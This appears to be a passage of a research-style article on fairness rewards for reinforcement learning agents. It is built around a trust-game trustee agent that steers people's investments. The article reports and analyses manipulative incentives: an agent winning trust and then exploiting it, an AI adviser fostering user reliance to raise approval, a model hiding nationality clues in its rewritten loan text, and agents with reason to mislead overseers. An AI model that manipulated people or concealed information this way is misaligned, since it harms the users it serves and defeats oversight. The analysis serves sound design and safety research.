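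The go/no-go task tests self-control. People press a key when they see a common symbol but must not press it for a rare one, which appears in a tenth of the 350 trials. The agent controlled only the timing of the rare symbols and received no information about the person's responses. It placed more rare symbols towards the end, where people in the training data had made more mistakes. The 139 people who faced this schedule made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the symbols in random order. A schedule can therefore lead people to make more mistakes even if it doesn't adapt to their responses, though the effect here was modest.

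### Later experiments with people

Follow-up studies with people have mostly used the bandit task. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) describes an academic competition to bias people's choices in this task. The organisers wanted to find out whether mathematical models of choice do this better than psychological principles. They recruited 3,521 people and assigned each to one of the competing reward schedules.

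*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning method, which its designers built by hand around people's liking for patterns. Rewards appeared on the target at regular intervals that slowly lengthened. If the person tried the other option, the pattern stopped and restarted only after they returned to the target. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the rate the trained agent reached in 2020. Steering people this strongly in such a simple task therefore does not require a neural network or reinforcement learning.

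The competition also provides a measure of lost rewards, which the FAIR results lack. Under the winning method, people who divided their choices fairly evenly between the options collected 28 rewards on average, while the rest collected 24.6, slightly below the 25 expected from choosing at random. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues explain that people who stuck with the target option missed rewards on the other one. People's own play determined which group they were in, so the difference may not be entirely due to the steering, but the pattern clearly drew people towards an option worth no more than the other.

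Nobody appears to have repeated the FAIR test with a new group of people. *(Re)building Cooperation* (2026) has a similar set-up but reverses the roles. People played two 15-round trust games as the trustee, against a computer investor that the researchers had fitted to human play. The investor switched between three hidden states, each with its own pattern of investing. It imitated human investors and had no objective, so the experiment can't show what an agent trained for fairness does to people.

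### Language models as investors

Zhang and colleagues had the language models GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 play the investor. All four are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but they show what the same fair objective leads to with very different partners.

Each model received a written description of the game, the instruction to maximise its own earnings and a record of the rounds so far. It answered with the amount to invest. The researchers first collected 200 games per model against a random trustee. They then repeated the 2020 procedure, fitting a learner model to each language model's choices and training separate MAX and FAIR trustees against that learner model. Finally, they ran 50 games with each language model and its trustees. For human players, they used the 2020 results.

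| Investor | Against MAX | Against FAIR |
|---|---|---|
| People | The trustee earned 273 | People kept investing as the repayment rate fell; both sides earned a lot |
| GPT-3.5 | The trustee earned 377 | The model invested heavily despite little or no early repayment; the trustee repaid more later |
| Gemini-1.5 | The trustee earned 205 and the model 224 | The model invested more after high early repayments, then held steady at a moderate level |
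| GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 | The trustee earned less than the model | The models steadily cut their investments; both sides earned less |

In Gemini-1.5's games with MAX, the two totals add up to 429 units, which means that Gemini-1.5 invested about 11.5 units per round. It finished 24 units above its outside option, so a profit-seeking trustee can leave its investor better off than if they had never dealt with each other. Against a trustee earning 377, GPT-3.5 could have finished above its outside option only by investing nearly 19 of its 20 units per round.

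GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 were hard to steer. Both rarely invested more than 10 units, even after the highest repayments from the random trustee, and DeepSeek-V3's investments barely reacted to repayments. MAX had to make occasional high repayments to keep the two models investing. FAIR could not get them to invest much either, even though its objective was an even split. Their low investments protected them from a selfish partner but reduced their earnings with a fair one.

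FAIR repaid people generously at first and less later, but it repaid GPT-3.5 little or nothing at first and more later. The reward was the same in both cases, so the fair objective does not itself require a generous opening. FAIR appears to have learned that opening because of how people invest. GPT-3.5 kept sending money without early encouragement, so the agent could let an earnings gap build up and close it towards the end.

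The difference seems to have arisen because GPT-3.5's investments stayed high even when early repayments were poor, which left FAIR with enough money to divide at the end. Responsiveness alone doesn't explain it, since GPT-3.5 raised its investments after higher repayments about as much as people did when playing against the random trustee.

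## Why a reward for equal earnings leaves a reason to steer

A trustee can only divide what the investor sends. If the investor sends very little, the investor earns more than the trustee whatever the trustee does, and a trustee agent rewarded for equal earnings can improve its score only by getting the investor to send more. The trust game's payoffs determine when this happens.

### When equal earnings are possible

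If *I* is the investment in a round and *f* is the repayment fraction, the investor ends the round with 20 − *I* + 3*If* and the trustee with 3*I*(1 − *f*). The two are equal when

*f* = 2/3 − 10/(3*I*)

The trustee equalizes earnings by repaying one half after an investment of 20 units, one third after 10, one quarter after 8, and nothing after 5. Below 5 units the formula gives a negative fraction, so the trustee would have to take money that the investor never sent.

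Dezfouli and colleagues let FAIR repay only in multiples of 25%, so it could equalise earnings within a single round only when the investor sent 5, 8 or 20 units. Repaying 75% or 100% always leaves the investor with more than the agent in that round. An agent seeking equal earnings has a reason to repay that much only if it earned more than the investor in earlier rounds or expects the repayment to affect later investments.

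FAIR's reward depends on total earnings, so a later round can make up for a round with a low investment. In any one round, the trustee does best relative to the investor by keeping everything, which earns it 4*I* − 20 units more than the investor. Over ten rounds, its total can match the investor's only if the investments add up to at least 50 units, an average of 5 per round. If they add up to a smaller amount, *S*, the smallest possible gap is 200 − 4*S* units.

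How much the agent can gain by steering therefore depends on the person. If someone sent the typical 10 units every round whatever the agent repaid, an agent free to repay any amount could get a perfect score by always returning a third, and steering would add nothing. The agent has more to gain with cautious investors and with people who would invest less after a poor repayment.

The size of late investments also matters because it limits how far the agent can correct the totals. In the last round, going from no repayment to full repayment changes the gap by 6*I*, which is 60 units if the person sends 10 but only 12 if they send 2. An agent that cannot predict exactly where the totals will stand therefore has a reason to steer the person toward a large final investment. The drawback for FAIR was that each quarter step in repayment changes the gap by 1.5*I*, so with 20 units invested it could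 correct the totals only in jumps of 30.

### Winning trust and then drawing on it

Suppose the game has two rounds and the person would send 4 units in each. The agent's best response to those investments is to return nothing. The person finishes with 32 units and the agent with 24, a gap of 8.

Now suppose the agent returns 75% of the first tripled investment, or 9 of its 12 units. The person ends the round with 25 and the agent with 3. Encouraged, the person sends 16 units in the second round. The agent receives 48 and returns a quarter, so the person adds 16 to their total and the agent adds 36. The person finishes with 41 and the agent with 39, a gap of only 2.

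The agent has won the person's trust and then used it to improve its score from −8 to −2. This example is only an illustration, because the jump from 4 units to 16 is an assumption. The benefit of steering could also be larger than 6 points. Someone who got nothing back in round one might send nothing in round two, and would then finish with 36 units to the agent's 12, a gap of 24.

Whether the person has grounds for complaint depends on the baseline. They end up 9 units better off than if they had sent 4 units in each round and received nothing back, and 1 unit better off than if they had never invested. But if they had known how little the agent would return in round two, they could have kept their 20 units that round and finished with 45. By that baseline, the steering left them 4 units worse off.

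### Equal earnings can mean lower earnings

If the person sends 5 units in each of ten rounds and gets nothing back, both players finish with 150. If the person sends all 20 units each round and gets half of the tripled amount back, both finish with 300. The reward is zero, a perfect score, in both cases. But the person could have had 200 units by never investing, so they finish 50 units worse off in the first case and 100 better off in the second.

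When the totals are equal, each player has 100 + *S* units, where *S* is again the sum of the investments. A person who invests an average of less than 10 units a round therefore ends up with less than if they had invested nothing. But the agent scores −200 if the person never invests. If the agent persuaded that person to send 8 units a round and returned a quarter of the tripled amount, both would finish with 180. The agent's score would rise by 200 points, and the person would lose 20 units.

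The reward can also favour a loss that benefits nobody. Suppose the totals are level before the last round and the agent can repay only in quarters. If the person sends 12 units, the agent's best choice is to return half, which gives the person 26 for the round and the agent 18. If the person sends only 8, the agent can return a quarter and both get 18. The smaller investment leaves the agent's earnings the same and the person's 8 units lower, but it raises the score from −8 to 0. An agent that could predict this would have a reason to discourage the larger investment.

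Philosophers call this levelling down. Parfit (1991), in *Equality or priority*, used it against telic egalitarianism, the view that inequality is bad in itself. That view implies that a world where everyone is equally badly off is in one respect better than a world where some people are better off, which most people find hard to accept. Lang writes in *Levelling down revisited* that the badness of inequality seems to disappear "however equality is restored". The penalty in FAIR's reward also disappears however earnings are made equal.

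Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection by rejecting its assumption that an outcome cannot be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. A more common reply is that equality is only one value among several, so the loss of welfare can outweigh the gain in equality. Neither reply helps defend FAIR's reward, which contains nothing that could outweigh equality.

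Parfit's alternative is the priority view, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. *Equality and Priority* (Parfit, 1997) opens with Thomas Nagel's example of a family with a healthy child and a disabled one. The family can move to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish, or to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city, but Nagel thinks that helping the disabled child is more urgent. On the priority view, this is because the child is badly off, not because a sibling is better off, so there is no reason to make the healthy child's life worse.

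Levelling down also occurs in machine learning. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) cite a study of image-recognition systems in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap between groups by lowering every group's average recall (the share of true cases that a system finds). They partly blame the habit of reporting only the difference between groups, which doesn't show which groups did worse than before. They propose setting a minimum standard for each group, which in the trust game would correspond to a minimum payoff for the person.

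### Three changes to the reward

Four features of FAIR's training combine to make steering worthwhile or to make it potentially harmful:

- The reward comes only at the end, so the agent can recover an early overpayment later.
- Equality is out of reach when investments are low.
- The players' joint earnings do not count.
- The agent trained against a model of the person that reacted to repayments, so it could learn which repayments raise investments.

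A designer could penalise the gap in every round, add the players' joint earnings to the reward, or penalise any result that leaves the person below 200 units. Each change deals with only some of these features.

| Change to the reward | Early overpayment recoverable | Equality out of reach at low investment | Joint earnings ignored | Model reacts to repayments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise every round's gap | Removed | Remains | Remains | Remains |
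| Add joint earnings, with enough weight | Remains | Remains | Removed | Remains |
| Penalise totals below 200 | Remains | Remains | Partly removed | Remains |

Penalising the earnings gap in every round removes the advantage of steering in the two-round example. The generous opening brings a penalty of 22 points, and the smallest gap the agent can reach with the 16 units in round two is 4, for a total penalty of 26. Returning nothing on two investments of 4 brings a total penalty of only 8.

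In a longer game, however, steering can again lower the agent's total penalty. Suppose one generous opening leads the person to send all 20 units from then on, and the agent returns half each time. The penalty is 22 for the opening and zero afterwards, compared with 4 in every round without steering. Steering is therefore slightly worse over five rounds (22 against 20), slightly better over six (22 against 24) and much better over ten (22 against 40).

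Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, found a similar threshold in a mathematical model of an AI adviser whose reward in each round is the user's approval. The adviser can give its most useful answer, or a slightly less useful one that makes the user more reliant on it and so raises later approval. In the worked example, the second option immediately lowers approval by 0.1 points and moves the user 1% of the remaining distance to full reliance, where approval would be a full point higher in every round. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best policy never builds reliance in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round ones. Keeping sessions short can therefore remove the incentive to build reliance, but the user loses the benefits of an adviser that remembers them.

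There are other reasons to check fairness along the way. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of sending 40,000 vaccines to each of two countries over four months. One plan supplies the first country for two months and then the second, while the other sends each country 10,000 a month. Both plans end with equal totals, but the first plan gives the first country an advantage for a time.

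But *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) describes methods that look at each round separately as simple to compute but unable to secure fairness over time, because they ignore past allocations. In the trust game, splitting every round evenly also gives each player 10 + *I* units per round, so anyone who sends fewer than 10 earns less than they would by sending all 10.

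**Adding joint earnings.** Let *P* be the person's total and *T* the trustee's. The new reward is

−|*T* − *P*| + λ(*T* + *P*)

where λ is the weight on joint earnings. When λ is 1, this equals twice the smaller of the two totals, so the agent's score depends only on whoever is worse off. Taking a unit from the player who is ahead and giving it to nobody then gains the agent nothing, and when λ is above 1 it lowers the score. Any weight of at least 1 therefore ends the reward for levelling down.

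Adding joint earnings to the reward, with weight λ, also gives the agent a stronger reason to steer. Joint earnings are 200 + 2*S*, so each extra unit the person invests adds 2λ points to the reward, before counting any change in the earnings gap. FAIR had little to gain from influencing someone who reliably invested 10 units, but this agent would gain by moving them to 20. With a weight of 2, it would gain from an extra unit of investment even if the gap widened by 3 units.

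The change also doesn't guarantee that the person benefits. If investments stay at 6 units a round and λ is 1, the agent still scores highest with an equal split of 160 units each. Letting the person keep 200 would leave the agent with 120 and lower its score.

**Setting a floor.** The person finishes with at least 200 units if the agent repays, in total, at least what the person sent. A large enough penalty for repaying less rules out the result with 150 units each. But equal earnings then require average investments of at least 10 units a round instead of 5, so the agent has a reason to steer more people. If it can't raise their investments, it has to accept a larger gap. With investments of 5 units a round, the person ends with 200 and the agent with 100.

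A floor on the total also allows the agent to gain the person's trust and then exploit it. In the two-round example, the person's outside option is 40 units and they finish with 41, so the penalty would not apply.

Another way to use the outside option is to compare what each player gains by taking part. The person gains 3*If* − *I* in a round and the trustee gains 3*I*(1 − *f*). These are equal when *f* is two thirds, whatever the investment. An agent that can repay exactly two thirds gets a perfect score with any investor, including one who sends nothing, so it has no reason to raise investments. The person also never loses money at that rate.

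The drawback is that the person always finishes 200 units ahead, because under this reward the 20 units they receive each round count as theirs to keep. Whether that is fair depends on whether one thinks the trustee has a claim to an equal share of that money, which is the assumption behind FAIR's reward.

### Training an agent that does not plan ahead

Penalising the gap in every round removes the incentive to steer only if the agent also ignores later rounds. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents by rewarding each action only for the current step, though an overseer could add points for actions that seemed likely to be useful later. They proved that such an agent has no incentive to control what happens in later steps, whereas an ordinary agent does.

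In one of their tests, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided each loan from its own rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide clues to nationality in its wording and use them in its decisions. The model trained with the new method did not do this, and it scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

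An agent made safe in this way cannot learn a good long-term plan unless its overseer recognises the plan as good, and it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer. In the trust game, an agent that considers only the current round returns nothing on an investment of 4, leaving the person with 16 units instead of 20. An overseer could avoid this by rewarding generous openings, but would then be choosing how to steer the person.

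Short-sighted training can also fail to produce a short-sighted agent. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* describes a test based on the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own past self. Only the current reward counts, so the agent should always defect. Some Q-learning agents nevertheless learned to cooperate, which benefits their future selves. Some agents also learned to cooperate when an outer training loop repeatedly copied the best performers.

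Dezfouli and colleagues picked one of their trained agents by its results over whole simulated games. If a designer trained several short-sighted agents and picked one the same way, the choice could favour an agent that happened to steer well.

### Leaving influence out of the objective

A designer can remove the benefit of one kind of influence instead of limiting how far ahead an agent plans. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show in *Agent Incentives* how to look for such a benefit in a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. For FAIR, one such path runs from a repayment, through the person's later investments, to the final gap.

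A path shows that an incentive is possible, but not whether it exists or how strong it is. The same path is present when the reward compares the players' gains, yet an agent that can return two thirds has no reason to use it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the test also cannot distinguish honest trust-building from manipulation when both affect the reward through the same variable. It would flag an open promise to return half, even if the agent kept it, just as it would flag a misleading show of generosity.

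Everitt and colleagues apply their method to a program that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks, which can give it a reason to change users' opinions. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't increase its reward, but the program still has a reason to show posts that match those original preferences. The prediction must not include the effects of earlier posts, so they suggest training the model on posts shown individually.

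Farquhar and colleagues proposed path-specific objectives in 2022. To use one in the trust game, the designer would estimate what a person would invest with a default trustee, such as one that repays at random. The designer would then score the agent on the earnings gap its repayments would leave if the person made exactly those investments.

They illustrate its drawback with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts while a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river, takes the short path and earns 10 points. A path-specific agent, scored as if the person stayed put, takes the long way round and earns 1. But if the person falls in by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short path. Similarly, a trust-game agent of this kind could divide a large investment fairly if the person happened to make one, but it would gain nothing by encouraging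 the investment.

The method requires a causal model of the situation, a default to compare with, and a decision about which kinds of influence to exclude. Experiments alone generally can't establish the necessary effects over several steps, so the designer also needs a simulation or further assumptions.

The trust game also fits poorly with the condition that accidental effects be unlikely to do harm. Suppose the default investments in the two-round game are 4 and 4. In theory, the agent's best policy is to return nothing, which leaves a gap of 8. But a real person who gets nothing back may stop investing, and would then lose the 4 units they sent and leave a gap of 24. Requiring the agent to always return at least the person's stake would prevent that loss. But if the person kept sending 4 units, they would finish with 40 and the agent with 16, so the gap would still be 24.

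## Inequity aversion and related preferences as rewards

FAIR's reward counted only the gap between the two players' totals. Economists who study fairness usually keep the player's own earnings in the formula as well. In the best-known version, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, people value their own payoff but dislike both falling behind others and getting ahead of them. For player *i* in a group of *N*, the utility is

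*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

where *r* is a player's payoff and the sums run over all the other players. The weight α sets how much the player minds being behind, and β how much they mind being ahead. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, a player who has 30 units next to a partner with 10 gets a utility of 30 − 0.6 × 20 = 18. If the positions are reversed, the utility is 10 − 20 = −10. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β for most people, though later evidence on this is mixed.

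Including the player's own payoff in the formula removes part of the levelling-down problem. A player who is ahead and destroys one of their own units loses 1 and gains β, so they never benefit from doing this as long as β is below 1. But a player who is behind gains α for every unit that the other player loses, even if nobody receives it.

### What the utility makes a trustee do

Suppose the investor has sent 10 units, so that the trustee holds 30 and the investor 10. Each unit the trustee returns reduces its payoff by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, which changes its utility by 2β − 1. If β is above 1/2, the trustee returns money until each holds 20. It stops there because each further unit would lower its utility by 1 + 2α. If β is below 1/2, it returns nothing, unless it expects repayment to lead to larger investments later.

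Hula and colleagues used the β half of this formula, which they called guilt, in their 2018 model of the ten-round game, with weights of 0, 0.4 and 1. A trustee with a weight of 0.4 dislikes being ahead but would still keep everything in a one-round game. Any money it returns earlier in the ten-round game therefore serves to steer the investor, because it would keep that money if the later investments were already certain. With a weight of 1, a trustee that is ahead gains nothing from a larger lead.

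An even split leaves each side with 10 + *I* units, so each extra unit invested adds one unit to both payoffs. FAIR had little to gain from influencing someone who reliably sent 10 units a round. An inequity-averse trustee has a much stronger incentive to steer that person, because moving them to 20 units raises both payoffs from 20 to 30. This steering would therefore benefit the person as well as the trustee.

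As with FAIR, the person is better off than with their outside option only above 10 units a round, but this agent, unlike FAIR, has an incentive to continue past that point.

An investor who knew that the trustee would even out the payoffs in every round would send all 20 units, since that gives the investor the most money, so a trustee with β above 1/2 has nothing to gain from hiding its objective. A trustee with β below 1/2 does have something to gain, because an investor who knew that it would keep everything in the last round would send nothing in that round.

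If the person can't be told, or doesn't believe it, the agent may have to win their trust with a generous opening. The agent loses more utility by doing this when α, the weight on being behind, is higher. In the earlier example, a person sends 4 units a round. Assume that returning 9 of the first 12 raises every later investment to 16. If the utility compares payoffs round by round, the opening lowers the agent's utility by 9 + 18α, and each later round raises it by 14 + 4α. Making up the loss takes one later round with α = 0, two with α = 1, and three with α = 5. Five later rounds are enough whatever α is.

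### What happened when learning agents received it

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave this utility to learning agents in simple video games. In such games players earn rewards at different moments, so comparing them instant by instant would mean little. The researchers compared running totals instead:

*e*ⱼ(*t*) = γλ *e*ⱼ(*t* − 1) + *r*ⱼ(*t*)

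At every step, each player's running total *e* is multiplied by γλ, and the player's earnings from that step are then added. The agent's reward is its own earnings at that step minus the two penalties, which are calculated from *e* instead of *r*. Every agent could see everyone's running total.

Using running totals changes what the weights mean, because a single lead keeps reducing the agent's utility until it fades. If 95% of the total carries over at each step, a one-unit lead lowers utility by β at once, by 0.95β at the next step and so on, or by about 20β in all over a long game. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. That β is far below the threshold of 1/2 for a single round of the trust game, but when applied to running totals it can act like a much larger weight.

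Groups of five agents played two games in which they earned a point for each apple they collected. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean up waste, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples regrow more slowly where few are left, so agents who pick too fast ruin the supply for everyone. In both games, an agent can fine another: the agent imposing the fine loses 1 point and the target loses 50. Ordinary learners, rewarded only for their own apples, failed in both games.

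Each weight helped mainly in one game. In Cleanup, groups that disliked being ahead did well, with two of the five agents regularly cleaning. Disliking being behind did not help there, because fining a player who stays in the orchard doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, disliking being ahead helped only a little, but disliking being behind helped a lot, even when just one agent in five had this preference. That agent fined the others when they overharvested. The group kept its apple supply but lost much of its income to fines.

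Those fines changed how other agents behaved, but the agent may not have imposed them for that purpose. With α = 5, closing a gap of 10 with one of the four other players immediately adds 12.5 points of utility, while imposing the fine deducts 1 point. The agent would therefore have a reason to fine the leader even if fining could not change the leader's later behaviour. Under Ward and colleagues' test for intended effects, better harvesting could then be a side effect. A separate two-player game showed levelling down without any steering. Agents that disliked being behind pressed a button that destroyed the richer player's uncollected apples, although they gained none themselves.

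Delaying the inequity penalty eliminated its benefits. The penalty seems to have helped by immediately reducing the reward for selfish choices, so agents did not have to work out the long-term consequences. An agent trained this way may cooperate without planning how anyone will respond.

Hughes and colleagues also found that agents who disliked being ahead were easy to exploit, and that Cleanup groups succeeded only if nearly all their members had this preference. All the players were artificial, so the results don't show how people would respond to such an agent.

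### Putting fairness first and total earnings second

A learner can also switch between objectives instead of adding them together. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues describe a rule called fairness-mediated team learning, in which the learner prioritizes fairness when the players' payoffs differ and total payoff when their payoffs are close.

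Two players repeat a game such as the prisoner's dilemma. A strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. From time to time the learner considers a small random change to its strategy. With probability ω it accepts the change only if it would raise the two players' combined payoff. Otherwise it accepts only if the change would narrow the gap between them. The probability depends on the current gap, *d*:

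ω = exp(−*d*²/2σ²)

With σ = 0.1, the value in the researchers' main example, the learner looks at the combined payoff 100% of the time when the gap is zero, 61% of the time when it is 0.1, and 1% of the time when it is 0.3.

In that example, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the partner 2. Suppose both players always defect, and the partner is a selfish learner who accepts only changes that raise its own payoff. The two then change their strategies in a typical order:

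- Payoffs are equal at zero, so the fair learner looks at the combined payoff and starts to cooperate occasionally, which adds 1 to the total each time.
- The partner goes on defecting and pulls ahead. The fair learner now accepts changes that narrow the gap, such as cooperating less often after the partner has defected.
- Once the fair learner rewards cooperation strongly enough, the selfish partner earns more by cooperating too.

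We can work out how strong the reward has to be in a simple case. Let the fair learner cooperate with probability *p* after the partner cooperates and *q* after the partner defects. By cooperating once, the partner gives up 1 and raises its chance of receiving 2 in the next round by *p* − *q*. Cooperation therefore leaves the partner better off in the long run if 2(*p* − *q*) is greater than 1. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.1, the partner gains 1.4 on average for each 1 it gives up. If *q* rises to 0.5, it gains only 0.6, and a selfish partner does better by defecting.

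The fair learner checks how a new strategy would do against its partner's current one, without predicting how the partner will learn. It therefore changes the partner's incentives without planning the partner's later change of strategy. In every game the researchers studied, the selfish partner received at least as much on average as the fair learner.

In simulations from random starting strategies, two selfish learners reached an efficient outcome, meaning the highest combined payoff, in 6% of runs. Replacing one of them with a fair learner raised this to over 99%. Other games gave more varied results. They depend partly on what happens to the combined payoff if one player starts cooperating while the other still defects:

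| Game | Combined payoff when one of two defectors starts to cooperate | Efficient outcomes, two selfish learners | Efficient outcomes, one fair and one selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, main example | Rises from 0 to 1 | 6% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma where taking turns pays best | Rises from 0 to 8 | 5% | over 99% |
| Snowdrift game | Rises from −2 to 4 | 25% | 98% |
| Stag hunt, milder version | Rises from 4 to 5 | 63% | 90% |
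| Stag hunt, harsher version | Falls from 4 to 3 | 38% | 60% |
| Prisoner's dilemma with costly lone cooperation | Falls from 6 to 5 | 3% | 20% |

In a stag hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but cooperating alone is worse than joint defection. In the harsher version, joint cooperation pays 4 each and joint defection 2 each, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and the partner 3. Two defectors have equal payoffs, so the fair learner tries only to raise the total. If its partner always defects, cooperating would lower the total from 4 to 3, so the learner keeps defecting. McAvoy and colleagues proved that a player who maximises the total can get stuck at joint defection only when cooperating alone fails to raise it. Two fair learners can get stuck in the same way, because each changes its strategy separately.

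The rule needs to include both fairness and the total payoff. In the main example, a learner that valued only fairness often ended up with equal but low payoffs, and one that valued only the total was exploited by its selfish partner. A learner that combined fairness with its own payoff did about as badly as a selfish one.

Rewarding fairness alone causes a similar problem in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) simulated players who balanced their own payoff against a bonus for equal payoffs. When only the bonus counted, responders had no reason to prefer accepting an even split to rejecting it, since the payoffs are also equal when both players get nothing. When the bonus had a moderate weight,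 proposers offered half and responders became willing to accept less. Responders rarely faced such low offers, but their willingness to accept them would have cost them money if a proposer had turned selfish. Dealing with a reliably fair partner could therefore leave someone less protected against an unfair one.

In the trust game, a trustee can raise the combined payoff only by influencing how much the investor sends. When the players' payoffs are equal, fairness-mediated team learning would therefore favour whichever repayment policy draws the largest investments. If the investor sent nothing regardless of what the trustee did, the trustee would be stuck, much as in the harsher stag hunt.

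McAvoy and colleagues' human evidence comes from an earlier experiment, not from people playing against their learner. In that experiment, 60 students each played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against one of four fixed computer programs. The researchers compared a greedy program, which always took at least as much as the student, with a generous one, which never took more than the student. Cooperating more was equally profitable for students with either program. In the first three rounds, students cooperated 31.3% of the time with either program. By the last three, they cooperated 85.4% of the time with the generous program but only 33.3% with the greedy one.

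This suggests that people will give up money to avoid an unequal result, which helps a fair partner win cooperation. But McAvoy and colleagues also report that the difference disappeared when people knew in advance that they were playing against a computer. Fairness might therefore win less cooperation for an agent that identifies itself as a program, at least in a game like this one.

### Aiming for a ratio of payoffs

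Social value orientation is a term from psychology for how people weigh their own outcomes against those of others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a reward based on an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

*U* = *r* − *w* |θ* − θ|

The target angle θ* is 0° for a selfish agent, 45° for one that wants equal rewards and 90° for an altruistic one. The weight *w* sets how much a departure from the target matters. An agent with 30 units whose partner has 10 is at about 18°, well short of equality.

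Because the angle depends only on the ratio of the payoffs, a trustee can behave differently as the stakes rise. Suppose a trustee has a target of 45° and a weight of 30 per radian. If the investor sends 10 units, an even split gives the trustee a utility of 20 and keeping everything gives it about 16, so it splits. If the investor sends all 20, an even split gives it a utility of 30 and keeping all 60 units gives it about 36, so it keeps everything. This agent would have a reason to lead people from small investments, which it splits evenly, to a large one, which it keeps. Inequity aversion avoids this problem because the threshold for β is 1/2 however much the investor sends.

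In the experiments, McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on Cleanup and a version of Harvest, five at a time. When every agent had the same orientation, the average combined scores were:

| Target angle | Harvest version | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (selfish) | 588 | −10 |
| 45° (equal rewards) | 666 | 1 |
| 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 564 |

The agents that aimed for equality earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Altruistic populations earned far more, but a small share of their members collected most of the rewards. Mixing orientations helped in Cleanup, where mixed populations with an average orientation angle of 75° scored 1,939. In Harvest, however, those populations scored lower than the purely altruistic ones.

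Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, combined concern for others' rewards with concern for equality. For two players with positive rewards, their formula is

*u* = (*a* × own^ρ + (1 − *a*) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *a* is the weight on the agent's own reward. At ρ = 1 this is a weighted average of the two rewards. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the smaller of the two, so only the worse-off player counts. The researchers applied the formula to expected future rewards instead of past ones. Their agents earned more in total than inequity-averse agents and shared it more equally. Like McKee and colleagues, they tested only artificial agents.

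### Borrowing the weight from human guilt

All these rewards need a weight, and researchers usually choose it by trying several values. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to measure one in people instead. They used records of 40 people who chose between a safe payment and a gamble, sometimes for both themselves and a partner, and regularly rated their own happiness. They estimated how much more a partner's bad result lowered a person's happiness when that person, rather than the partner, had made the choice, and got 1.118.

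They then used this number to train agents on a similar task. If an agent gambled and the partner received less than the gamble's average payout, the agent lost 1.118 times the shortfall. These agents chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, close to the human rate of 48.4%. The rate fell to 39.8% when the multiplier was 1, 15.0% when it was 0.5, and 10.1% with no penalty.

The match is weak evidence that the calibration worked. The estimate has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with anything from a large negative weight to one above 15. The estimate is also in points of happiness per bad result, while the agents' penalty multiplies an amount of money, and there is no reason the same number should fit both. Mehta and Shah trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the gap between weights of 1 and 1.118.

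They call the weight neurally calibrated because an earlier analysis of the same experiment had linked this kind of guilt to activity in the left anterior insula, a brain region. But they fitted the weight to the happiness ratings and choices, without using the brain scans. The agents played only with each other, so matching the human rate of safe choices is no evidence of how people would react to them.

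This form of guilt applies only when the agent's own choice has left the partner short, regardless of who has more, so it differs from a dislike of being ahead. A trustee with a comparable penalty might have to make up any loss on the investor's stake but could keep all the profit. That would protect the person's outside option without making earnings equal.

### Unequal roles and rewards the agent can't see

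Comparing raw payoffs can be misleading when players start from different positions. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom gets five extra years whatever happens because of an earlier conviction. If both cooperate, the prisoner with the conviction serves 6 years and the other serves 1. If the prisoner with the conviction defects while the other cooperates, they serve 5 and 3 years. Defecting saves that prisoner one year and narrows the gap from 5 years to 2. A penalty of α for each year behind therefore makes defection more attractive by 3α, even though the original gap had nothing to do with how either prisoner behaved in the game.

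Demir and colleagues propose rescaling each agent's running total by the lowest and highest values it has reached. In the prison example, rescaling by the possible sentences gives both prisoners the same score when both cooperate, so neither is behind. In simulations with unequal roles, artificial agents learned to cooperate faster with the rescaled rewards than with the usual ones.

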